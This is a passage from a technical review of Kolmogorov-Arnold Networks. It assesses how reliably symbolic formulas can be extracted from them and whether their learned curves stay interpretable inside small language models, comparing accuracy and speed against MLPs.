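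Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025), in *KAN-SR*, give an example that involves KANs. They simulated a fermentation in which biomass $X$ grows by consuming a substrate $S$, and extracted an equation from noisy data:

$$\text{true: }\frac{dX}{dt}=\frac{30.87\,XS}{(X+121.87)(S+105.4)}\qquad\text{extracted: }\frac{dX}{dt}=\frac{0.25\,XS}{S+103.51}$$

The extracted equations, including two more for the substrate and the product, reproduced the test data closely but lack the factor $X+121.87$, which slows growth when biomass is high. In the simulations, the available substrate could produce only about 7 units of biomass, so the factor changed the growth rate by at most about 5 percent. At $X=122$, the extracted equation would predict roughly twice the true growth rate.

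Studies also differ in what they count as recovering a formula. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for equation discovery, requires the original formula up to a constant factor or offset. *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026) reports six successes out of six for a KAN, but counts a success when the main curves belong to the right family, such as exponentials. In one case, the fit to that family had an $R^2$ of only 0.905.

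The probability that a random start leads to the right formula is a better measure of stability. *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression* (2026) estimates this probability for trainable formulas other than KANs, with up to 256 runs for each combination of design and target. The same measurement on KANs would show directly whether extraction is stable.

The greedy method also poses a problem for faithfulness because it retrains the whole network while trying out functions. The final formula describes the retrained network exactly but may not describe the original one. Using the formula to explain the original network would require comparing the two networks' hidden values as well as their outputs.

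### Building named functions into training

Extraction after training also fails when the curves do not resemble any short formula. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2025) measure "symbolic fidelity", the share of a network's active curves that a short sum of named functions can match within a set tolerance. This differs from faithfulness because it concerns single curves rather than the whole computation.

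On data from a power plant, standard KANs explained about 93 percent of the variation in output. In the median network, sums of three named functions matched none of the active curves to within 1 percent of the curve's own variation, but matched about three quarters of them to within 10 percent.

Even a simple target can produce such curves. A KAN with no hidden units learns $x^3+x^2+x$ as a single curve, which two named functions can match. With three hidden units, the KAN is still very accurate, but in the median run two named functions match none of its curves at the 1 percent tolerance. The curves only have to produce the right output together, and ordinary training does not favour curves that named functions can match.

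Bagrow and Bongard build each curve from a list of named functions, other standard terms and a spline, and training can switch off any of these terms. Every active term adds to the penalty, and the spline adds the most. On the power plant data, these networks were slightly more accurate than standard Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), and three named functions matched 70 percent of the new networks' active curves to within 1 percent.

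The method did less well on ten standard test formulas, each tried with three network shapes. The median error was at most 1 percent of the target's standard deviation in 23 of the 30 cases, compared with 29 for standard KANs. On $\sin(x^2)\cos(x)-1$, the largest networks had a median $R^2$ of 0.80 over ten random starts, and the middle half of the runs ranged from 0.27 to 0.92. So building in named functions can make the curves easier to name but still leave the result sensitive to the random start.

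*SINDy-KANs* (Howard, Brunton and colleagues, 2026) keeps the splines but trains them to resemble named functions. SINDy is an established method that describes a changing system with as few terms as possible from a chosen list. At each training step, a SINDy-KAN fits a sparse combination of such terms to every spline. Training reduces the errors of the spline network and its symbolic version together, and a penalty pushes unneeded coefficients towards zero.

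They tested it on $\cos(x^2+y)$ with 1,000 examples and a list containing only constants, $x$, $x^2$, sine and cosine. The result was

$$0.9999\cos(1.0000x^2+0.9999y)$$

The original KAN software returned a formula without any $x^2$ term:

$$0.02002x-0.0275y-0.5642\sin(1.7946x-0.1641y+3.4794)$$

For a while during training, the SINDy-KAN's formula was $\sin(x^2+y+\pi/2)$, which is the same function as $\cos(x^2+y)$. Any measure of stability has to treat these two formulas as equal.

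In other examples, the extracted formulas depended on the network's shape and on noise in the data. For a damped pendulum, a smaller network added a false term, $-0.0185x$, that a deeper one left out. For a system of three linear equations, the method found the right terms with 6 percent noise. With 31 percent noise, it added false cubic terms, and the equation $dz/dt=-0.3z$ came out as $-0.162z-0.096z^3$. Howard and colleagues report individual examples like these but no recovery rate over repeated runs. They expect the equations to become harder to interpret as the number of inputs grows.

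Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-KAN*, drop the splines. Each unit has a few candidate connections, each of which passes a weighted sum of all the unit's inputs through a mixture of named functions. Training gradually sharpens the mixtures. The program then keeps one connection and one function per unit, can remove units that contribute little, and refines the remaining constants. The result looks much like an MLP in which every unit has its own activation function. Liu and colleagues had found a similar design harder to interpret than KANs, though that design's curves did not come from a list of named functions.

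Faroughi and colleagues write that Symbolic-KAN "reliably recovers correct primitive terms", but they too give no recovery rate, and their examples do not support the word "reliably". On $x^2$, the network correctly kept a straight line followed by a square. On

$$\frac{\sin(3x)}{1+x^2}+0.4\cos(5x)$$

it kept six units, including sines, a cosine and a function of the form $1/(1+x^2)$. These functions all occur in the target, but the relative error of 0.8 percent shows that the network combined them into an approximation and not the formula itself.

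Their experiment with a differential equation whose solution is $\sin^3(6x)$ is more telling, because the extracted functions changed with the range of $x$ even though the true solution stayed the same. When $x$ ran from $-2$ to $2$, the first layer had one cosine, two exponentials and three squares. When the range was twice as wide, it had sines, a cosine and straight lines, and no exponentials remained anywhere in the network.

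For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustained oscillation, the network again chose different functions when the length of the observation period changed. Much of that change is harmless, because a cosine is a shifted sine and the network can learn the shift. But the number of straight lines also fell, from six for the shorter period to three for the longer one. The network estimated the equation's constants well, although the researchers had supplied the equation's form, so it only had to learn the solution and the constants.

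### Comparison with dedicated symbolic regression

Sovrano and colleagues compare only different ways of using KANs. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez compare their method, KAN-SR, with eight symbolic regression programs on a harder version of the Feynman equations, in which the inputs cover more realistic ranges. The table gives the share of equations solved by KAN-SR and by PySR, the best of the other programs on the data without irrelevant inputs:

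| Equations | KAN-SR | PySR | KAN-SR, irrelevant inputs added | PySR, irrelevant inputs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93.3% | 60.0% | 86.7% | 20.0% |
| Medium | 60.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% | 5.0% |
| Hard | 12.0% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

These are the best recovery results for a method that uses KANs among the studies discussed here. However, they provide little evidence about extracting formulas from trained deep networks, because KAN-SR mostly avoids deep networks. It can first try a list of simple formulas. It also looks for symmetries and ways to split the problem into smaller ones, then fits single-layer KANs to what remains. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez disabled the option of deeper KANs in all their experiments.

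KAN-SR takes its splitting strategy from an earlier program, AI Feynman, which solved only 30 percent of the easy equations and 2.5 percent of the medium ones. Splitting alone therefore probably does not explain KAN-SR's success, but the comparison does not show how much the KANs contributed. The scores for the other programs also come from an earlier study, not from new runs. With noise equal to a tenth of the signal, the share of easy equations that KAN-SR solved fell to 53.3 percent.

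The standard for recovery has since risen outside KAN research. *MorphingNet* (2026) describes a network that is itself a formula, along with a procedure that simplifies it after training. The procedure found the exact formula in 96 of 104 cases where the necessary functions were available. In one case, it reduced a network with 92 operations and 1,478 constants to a formula with 6 operations and 9 constants. The test problems differ from those used for KAN-SR, so the recovery rates don't show which method is better.

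### Tests with people

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes an experiment on how well people can work out the outputs of decision trees, logistic regression and neural networks, first for one input and then for a slightly different one. There seems to be no comparable study of KANs, and none in which people used a KAN's curves or formulas to correct its mistakes.

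The closest evidence comes from Bagrow and Bongard's checks of their own models. Concrete normally gets stronger as it ages, but the median standard KAN predicted a clear loss of strength at some age for 63.5 percent of the recipes they tested, compared with 8.8 percent for their own networks. They found these errors by changing the age in the input and seeing how the prediction changed, a test that works equally well on networks whose curves nobody can read.

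## Whether the curves stay simple inside language models

KANs have produced readable results mostly on problems with a few named inputs, such as two velocities or the ingredients of concrete. Even the knot network had only 17 inputs. Bagrow and Bongard's networks for the concrete problem had 448 edge functions, of which a median of 61 stayed active. A person could look at all 61 in about an hour, at a minute each.

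A language model has far more connections, and nobody knows a formula that it should recover. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) trained a very small language model with 884,736 edge functions. That is too many to inspect by eye, so they used a computer to measure every curve.

### An audit of every curve

The model is a six-layer transformer that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by 384 numbers. In each layer, an attention block combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. The feed-forward block is normally an MLP, but Alves and Vicente replaced it with a single KAN layer that has 384 inputs and 384 outputs, and therefore 147,456 edge functions. The attention blocks are ordinary, so understanding every curve would not explain what attention does.

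The training text was 60,000 short exchanges in which a chatbot talks like a fish. Each edge function is a multiple of the SiLU plus a cubic spline with a grid size of 2.

Alves and Vicente measured how far each curve $f$ is from a straight line with the nonlinearity score

$$\mathrm{NLS}(f)=\frac{\|f-f_{\text{affine}}\|_2}{\|f\|_2+\epsilon}$$

where $f_{\text{affine}}$ is the straight line that fits the curve best and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They counted a curve as nonlinear if its score was above 0.1. They also measured each curve's activity, which Alves, in *KAN for Language Models*, defines as $\|f\|_2/\sqrt n$ for a curve sampled at $n$ points. This is the curve's typical height, and a curve is inactive if it is at most 0.01.

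By these definitions, 87.8 percent of the curves were nonlinear and only 0.4 percent were inactive. But a curve needs little bending to count as nonlinear. Between $-1$ and $1$, $x+0.2x^2$ already scores 0.10, and $x+0.6x^2$ scores 0.28, the median in the model. The SiLU alone scores about 0.23, and every edge function contains a multiple of it, so even an untrained network can pass this test. An untrained network of the same design had 88.7 percent nonlinear curves and 0.52 percent inactive ones, so neither figure shows an effect of training.

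Alves and Vicente tried to fit each of the 50 most active curves in each layer with a straight line, a quadratic, a cubic, a sigmoid, a hyperbolic tangent or $x\cdot\mathrm{SiLU}(x)$. The best fit was usually a cubic, and for 93.3 percent of these curves at least one of the six functions reached an $R^2$ above 0.99. In an untrained network the share was about 63 percent, so training made the most active curves simpler.

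The test covers only 300 curves, about 0.03 percent of the total. Alves and Vicente also warn against treating the fits as laws, because low-degree polynomials approximate most smooth curves well over a limited range.

### Finer grids

With a grid size of 2, a cubic spline has five coefficients. Every edge function is then a mixture of only six fixed shapes, one of which is the SiLU, and such a mixture has little room to wiggle. To find out how much of the simplicity comes from this restriction, Alves and Vicente trained the same model with finer grids:

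| Grid size | Fixed shapes in the mixture | Validation loss | Active curves fitted by a simple function | Variation captured by four shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.288 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 9 | 0.312 | 18.7% | 91% |
| 10 | 14 | 0.371 | 13.3% | 75% |
| 20 | 24 | 3.02 | 1% | 62% |

The validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text it did not see in training. A loss of 0.288 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 75 percent, and a loss of 0.371 means about 69 percent. The last column shows the share of the variation among a layer's curves that a mix of the four most useful shapes can reproduce. The model with a grid size of 20 never trained properly, so its row is weak evidence about the curves of a working model.

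Alves and Vicente call the first three losses comparable, which is somewhat generous, since the loss gap between grid sizes 2 and 10 is about seven times the gap between the grid-2 KAN and an ordinary MLP. Some of the roughness at grid size 10 could therefore come from incomplete training, although they doubled the number of training steps for that model. Incomplete training is a less likely explanation for the change from grid size 2 to 5, where the loss rises by only 0.024 while the share of curves with a simple fit falls by about four fifths.

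Much of the simplicity at grid size 2 must come from the choice of basis, the set of fixed shapes that the network can mix, because the models with finer grids did not learn similar curves. A finer grid can at least approximately reproduce the coarse grid's curves, so those models should have learned similar ones if predicting text required simple curves or if training favoured them.

The last column supports this. Four shapes capture 99.9 percent of the variation at grid size 2 and 91 percent at grid size 5, both before and after training. Training makes a difference only at grid size 10, where it raises the figure from 65 to 75 percent.

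Defenders of KANs can reasonably reply that the coarse grid gave the lowest loss of the four, so using it keeps the curves simple without hurting the model's accuracy. But the curves are then simple because the designer chose a coarse grid, so their simplicity is not a finding about language. The difficulty of the task then lies mainly in how hundreds of thousands of curves combine. Bagrow and Bongard's training method, which favours curves that named functions can match, might keep curves simple on finer grids too, but they tested it only on small problems.

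The grid-2 results do not depend on the fish data. Alves and Vicente repeated the audit on models trained on BabyLM, a collection of about 10 million words that includes transcribed speech and speech to children. In the trained models, 92.8 percent of the most active curves had a simple fit, compared with 64.3 percent in an untrained model. The averages hardly changed between random seeds, but they cover whole models, so they don't show whether a particular curve would reappear in a second training run.

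### Removing the least active curves

The audit's measure of activity helps identify curves the model can do without. When Alves and Vicente removed the least active 20 to 25 percent of the curves, the loss rose by less than 0.005. Removing curves at random did much more damage. With half of them gone, the loss was 1.87, compared with 0.355 when the least active half was removed.

An ordinary MLP could be pruned about as much. Alves and Vicente ranked its hidden units by how strongly they responded to data and removed the weakest. Removing 40 percent raised its loss by about 0.03, compared with 0.02 for the KAN. When they chose the units at random, removing 30 percent raised the MLP's loss by only about 0.01, compared with 0.2 for the KAN. The KAN does have the small advantage that one can calculate the activity of its curves from the weights without running the model on data.

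Pruning a quarter of the curves does not make the model readable, because more than 660,000 remain and viewing them would still take about 460 days. A model as wide as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have four times as many curves per layer. Alves considers it infeasible to study every edge individually at that size. A computer could probably still calculate the averages, but a person would need more than 13 years to look at the plots for all twelve of GPT-2's layers.

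### Reading curves off an ordinary network

Nearly all language models in use have ordinary feed-forward blocks, so it would be more useful to extract one-variable curves from a network that someone has already trained. Alves and Vicente tried a simple version of this on their MLP. They set all inputs of a feed-forward block except one to zero, varied the remaining input $a$ over the range it takes in practice, and recorded one output:

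$$g_{j,i}(a)=W_{\text{out}}[j,:]\;\phi\bigl(W_{\text{in}}[:,i]\,a+b_{\text{in}}\bigr)+b_{\text{out}}[j]$$

Here $\phi$ is the activation function GeLU, the $W$'s are the block's weights and the $b$'s are its constants. The resulting curves look much like those of a KAN, with a median nonlinearity score of 0.268 compared with 0.281 for the KAN.

The curves of a KAN layer add up to exactly what the layer computes, but the probe's curves for an MLP do not. An MLP applies its activation function after adding up the inputs, so the effect of one input depends on the others. For example, a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ for inputs between 0 and 1 outputs zero whenever either input is zero. The curve for each input is therefore flat when the other is held at zero, yet the unit outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Alves and Vicente say the probe is not a faithful description of the MLP, and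 they use it only for comparison.

Distillation avoids setting the other inputs to zero. It trains a simpler model to imitate the outputs of an existing network on realistic data. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, did this with a sum of one-variable curves,

$$\hat F(x)=h_0+\sum_i h_i(x_i)$$

where each $h_i$ is either a spline or a combination of decision trees. This is simpler than Kolmogorov's formula, since it has no outer functions. They then measured the fidelity of the explanation, which is the typical difference between the network's output and the sum of the curves.

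Tan and colleagues tested an artificial target that was a sum of one-variable functions, with values between about $-7$ and $9$. The difference for splines was 0.07, and it rose to 0.35 after they added three terms that combine variables. One of these terms was $x_1x_2$, with both variables between $-1$ and $1$. It did not change the curve for $x_2$, because raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the term when $x_1=1$ and subtracts 1 when $x_1=-1$, and these effects cancel on average. The plot therefore does not show that the network uses the product.

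On real data, the accuracy lost by using the curves depends on how much the network combines its inputs. For one set of credit records, the curves predicted the outcomes as well as the network did. For bicycle rentals, the curves' error was 0.98 and the network's was 0.38, so the network had evidently learned a lot about combinations of inputs that the curves could not express.

An imperfect explanation can still reveal a mistake in a network. In the credit network, one curve rose with the number of months since a person last opened an account, although the credit experts expected it to fall. When Tan and colleagues changed this input in the network itself, the prediction rose for 70 percent of the people in the data, which showed that the curve reflected something real in the network.

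Each of these networks had at most 46 inputs, all of them named. In *SymTorch*, the closest attempt on a language model, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) replaced feed-forward blocks of the trained model Qwen2.5-1.5B with formulas. They first compressed each block's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8, using principal components, the weighted sums that retain the most variation. A symbolic regression program then searched for eight formulas, each able to use any of the 32 inputs.

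Replacing one block raised the model's perplexity by 0.444, and replacing four raised it by about 3. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) Most of this increase came from the compression. When the researchers kept the original MLP but compressed its input and output in the same way, the perplexity was nearly as high in most of their tests.

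The formulas are therefore good substitutes for the compressed blocks, but the compression discards part of what the original blocks did. The results also come from the blocks whose replacement does the least harm, since the researchers replaced those first. The formulas did better than leaving the blocks out, so they capture some of what the blocks do. But each formula takes several variables, and the results don't show that a sum of one-variable curves would work as well.

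### Accuracy and speed

Alves and Vicente also tested whether KANs can compete with MLPs in language models. On BabyLM, they compared four main designs with about 13.8 million parameters each, using ten random seeds per design. Two are ordinary: an MLP with GeLU, and SwiGLU, a variant common in large language models in which some units scale the outputs of others. The other two are from the KAN family, one building its curves from Chebyshev polynomials and the other from ratios of polynomials.

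The main benchmark, BLiMP, contains 59,875 pairs of sentences that differ in a point of grammar. A model gets a pair right when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would yield 50 percent.

| Feed-forward block | Validation loss | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3.770 | 63.03% | 54.11% |
| Chebyshev polynomials | 3.781 | 62.77% | 53.95% |
| Ratios of polynomials | 3.800 | 63.13% | 54.02% |
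| MLP with GeLU | 3.820 | 62.44% | 54.42% |

All four designs score between 62.4 and 63.1 percent on BLiMP, where the design with ratios of polynomials has a small but statistically reliable lead over the MLP. The MLP scores highest on the BLiMP supplement. On EWoK, a test of world knowledge, all four do no better than guessing.

The four designs in the table score about the same, but neither of the two KANs among them has a separate learned curve on each connection. Both apply a few shared curves to the inputs and then use ordinary weights. The spline KAN, whose curves Alves and Vicente audited, scored about 59 percent on a shorter version of BLiMP, compared with about 63 percent for the four designs in the table. The spline KAN lacks the wide hidden layer of an MLP, and in the fish experiments it had 15 percent fewer parameters, which may explain part of the gap. A variant with a tiny neural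 network on each connection also scored about 59 percent.

Researchers working on images had already made the same trade. In *Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer*, Yang and Wang (2025) report the results of putting standard KAN layers into transformers that classify ImageNet photographs. The smallest model reached 64.9 percent accuracy instead of 72.7, the next larger one reached 62.9 instead of 78.8, and the largest failed to train.

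They therefore designed a layer that computes

$$W\,F(x)$$

where $W$ is an ordinary matrix of weights and $F$ applies a learned ratio of polynomials to each input. The inputs form eight groups, and all inputs in a group share one curve. With this layer, the largest model reached 82.3 percent. An ordinary transformer of the same size reached 79.1 percent, or 81.8 percent with the training recipe on which Yang and Wang based theirs, so the fair comparison gives a lead of half a point.

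A standard KAN layer with 384 inputs and 384 outputs has 147,456 curves. The layer designed by Yang and Wang would have 8 curves and 147,456 weights. Eight curves are easy to plot, but most of what the layer has learned is in the weights, as in an MLP. Yang and Wang describe the design as a specialized MLP. At their smallest model size, giving an MLP a learned activation function raised its accuracy from 72.7 to 73.6 percent, about half of the improvement from the full design, which reached 74.6 percent.

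The shared curves require little extra arithmetic, but they can be very slow. *FlashKAT* (Raffel and Chen, 2025) found that these image models took 102 to 123 times as long per training step as ordinary ones of the same size, because the processor spent most of its time waiting for memory. Their rewritten software trains up to 86.5 times faster, so most of the slowness was avoidable. Alves and Vicente measured a smaller gap when running feed-forward blocks without training them. On an Nvidia graphics processor, the block with Chebyshev polynomials took 5.5 times as long as the MLP, and the one with ratios of polynomials took 4.5 times as long.

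KANs did not do better in larger language models either. With about 125 million parameters, the variant with a tiny network on each connection had a perplexity of 20.96 on Wikipedia text, compared with 16.58 for an MLP. With 286 million parameters, the better of two models with shared ratios of polynomials used 0.8904 bits to encode each byte of text, compared with 0.8464 for a SwiGLU model. Training the KAN-style model for twice as many steps with gentler settings lowered its figure to 0.8616, which was still worse than the SwiGLU model's after half as many steps. Each result comes from a single run, and Alves and Vicente do not conclude that KANs can never compete.

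### Curves over numbers without names

Faster software and better training might remove many of these problems, but the curves would still be hard to interpret. When a KAN learns to add velocities, its curves apply to quantities that a physicist can name. In a language model, a curve might show how the 117th internal number of a token affects the 52nd. Even if that curve were a perfect cubic, a reader would know the exact relation between the two numbers but not what either one represents.

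Barez and colleagues discuss a likely reason why these numbers are so hard to name, which is that networks often mix several features in one unit. As an invented example, let $F$ be 1 if a text is in French and 0 otherwise, and let $Q$ be 1 if it is a question. Suppose the network stores these features in two internal numbers, $u=F+Q$ and $v=F-Q$, and that the curves leading from them to an output are $u^2$ and $-v^2$. The output is then

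$$(F+Q)^2-(F-Q)^2=4FQ$$

This is 4 for a French question and 0 for any other text, so the output detects French questions. The plots show one parabola that opens upwards and another that opens downwards. These curves are simple and describe the computation exactly, but a reader could not tell from them that the network detects French questions.

To find that out, one has to know what $u$ and $v$ represent, for example by checking which texts make them large. Researchers can also search a trained network for its features with methods such as sparse autoencoders, which Barez and colleagues report have worked on models with billions of parameters. But when the first curve is rewritten in terms of the features, it becomes $(F+Q)^2$, which depends on two features at once. The network consists of one-variable curves only when it is described by its own internal numbers, and it may lose that form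 when it is described in terms a person would understand.

The formulas in *SymTorch* have the same weakness, because their variables are principal components. The method worked much better on a network that predicts the motion of particles, where it recovered the correct force laws. The researchers had designed one part of that network to compute the force between two particles, so they knew what its inputs and outputs meant. Alves leaves for future research the question of which edges in the fish model are responsible for talk about fish and which for everything else.
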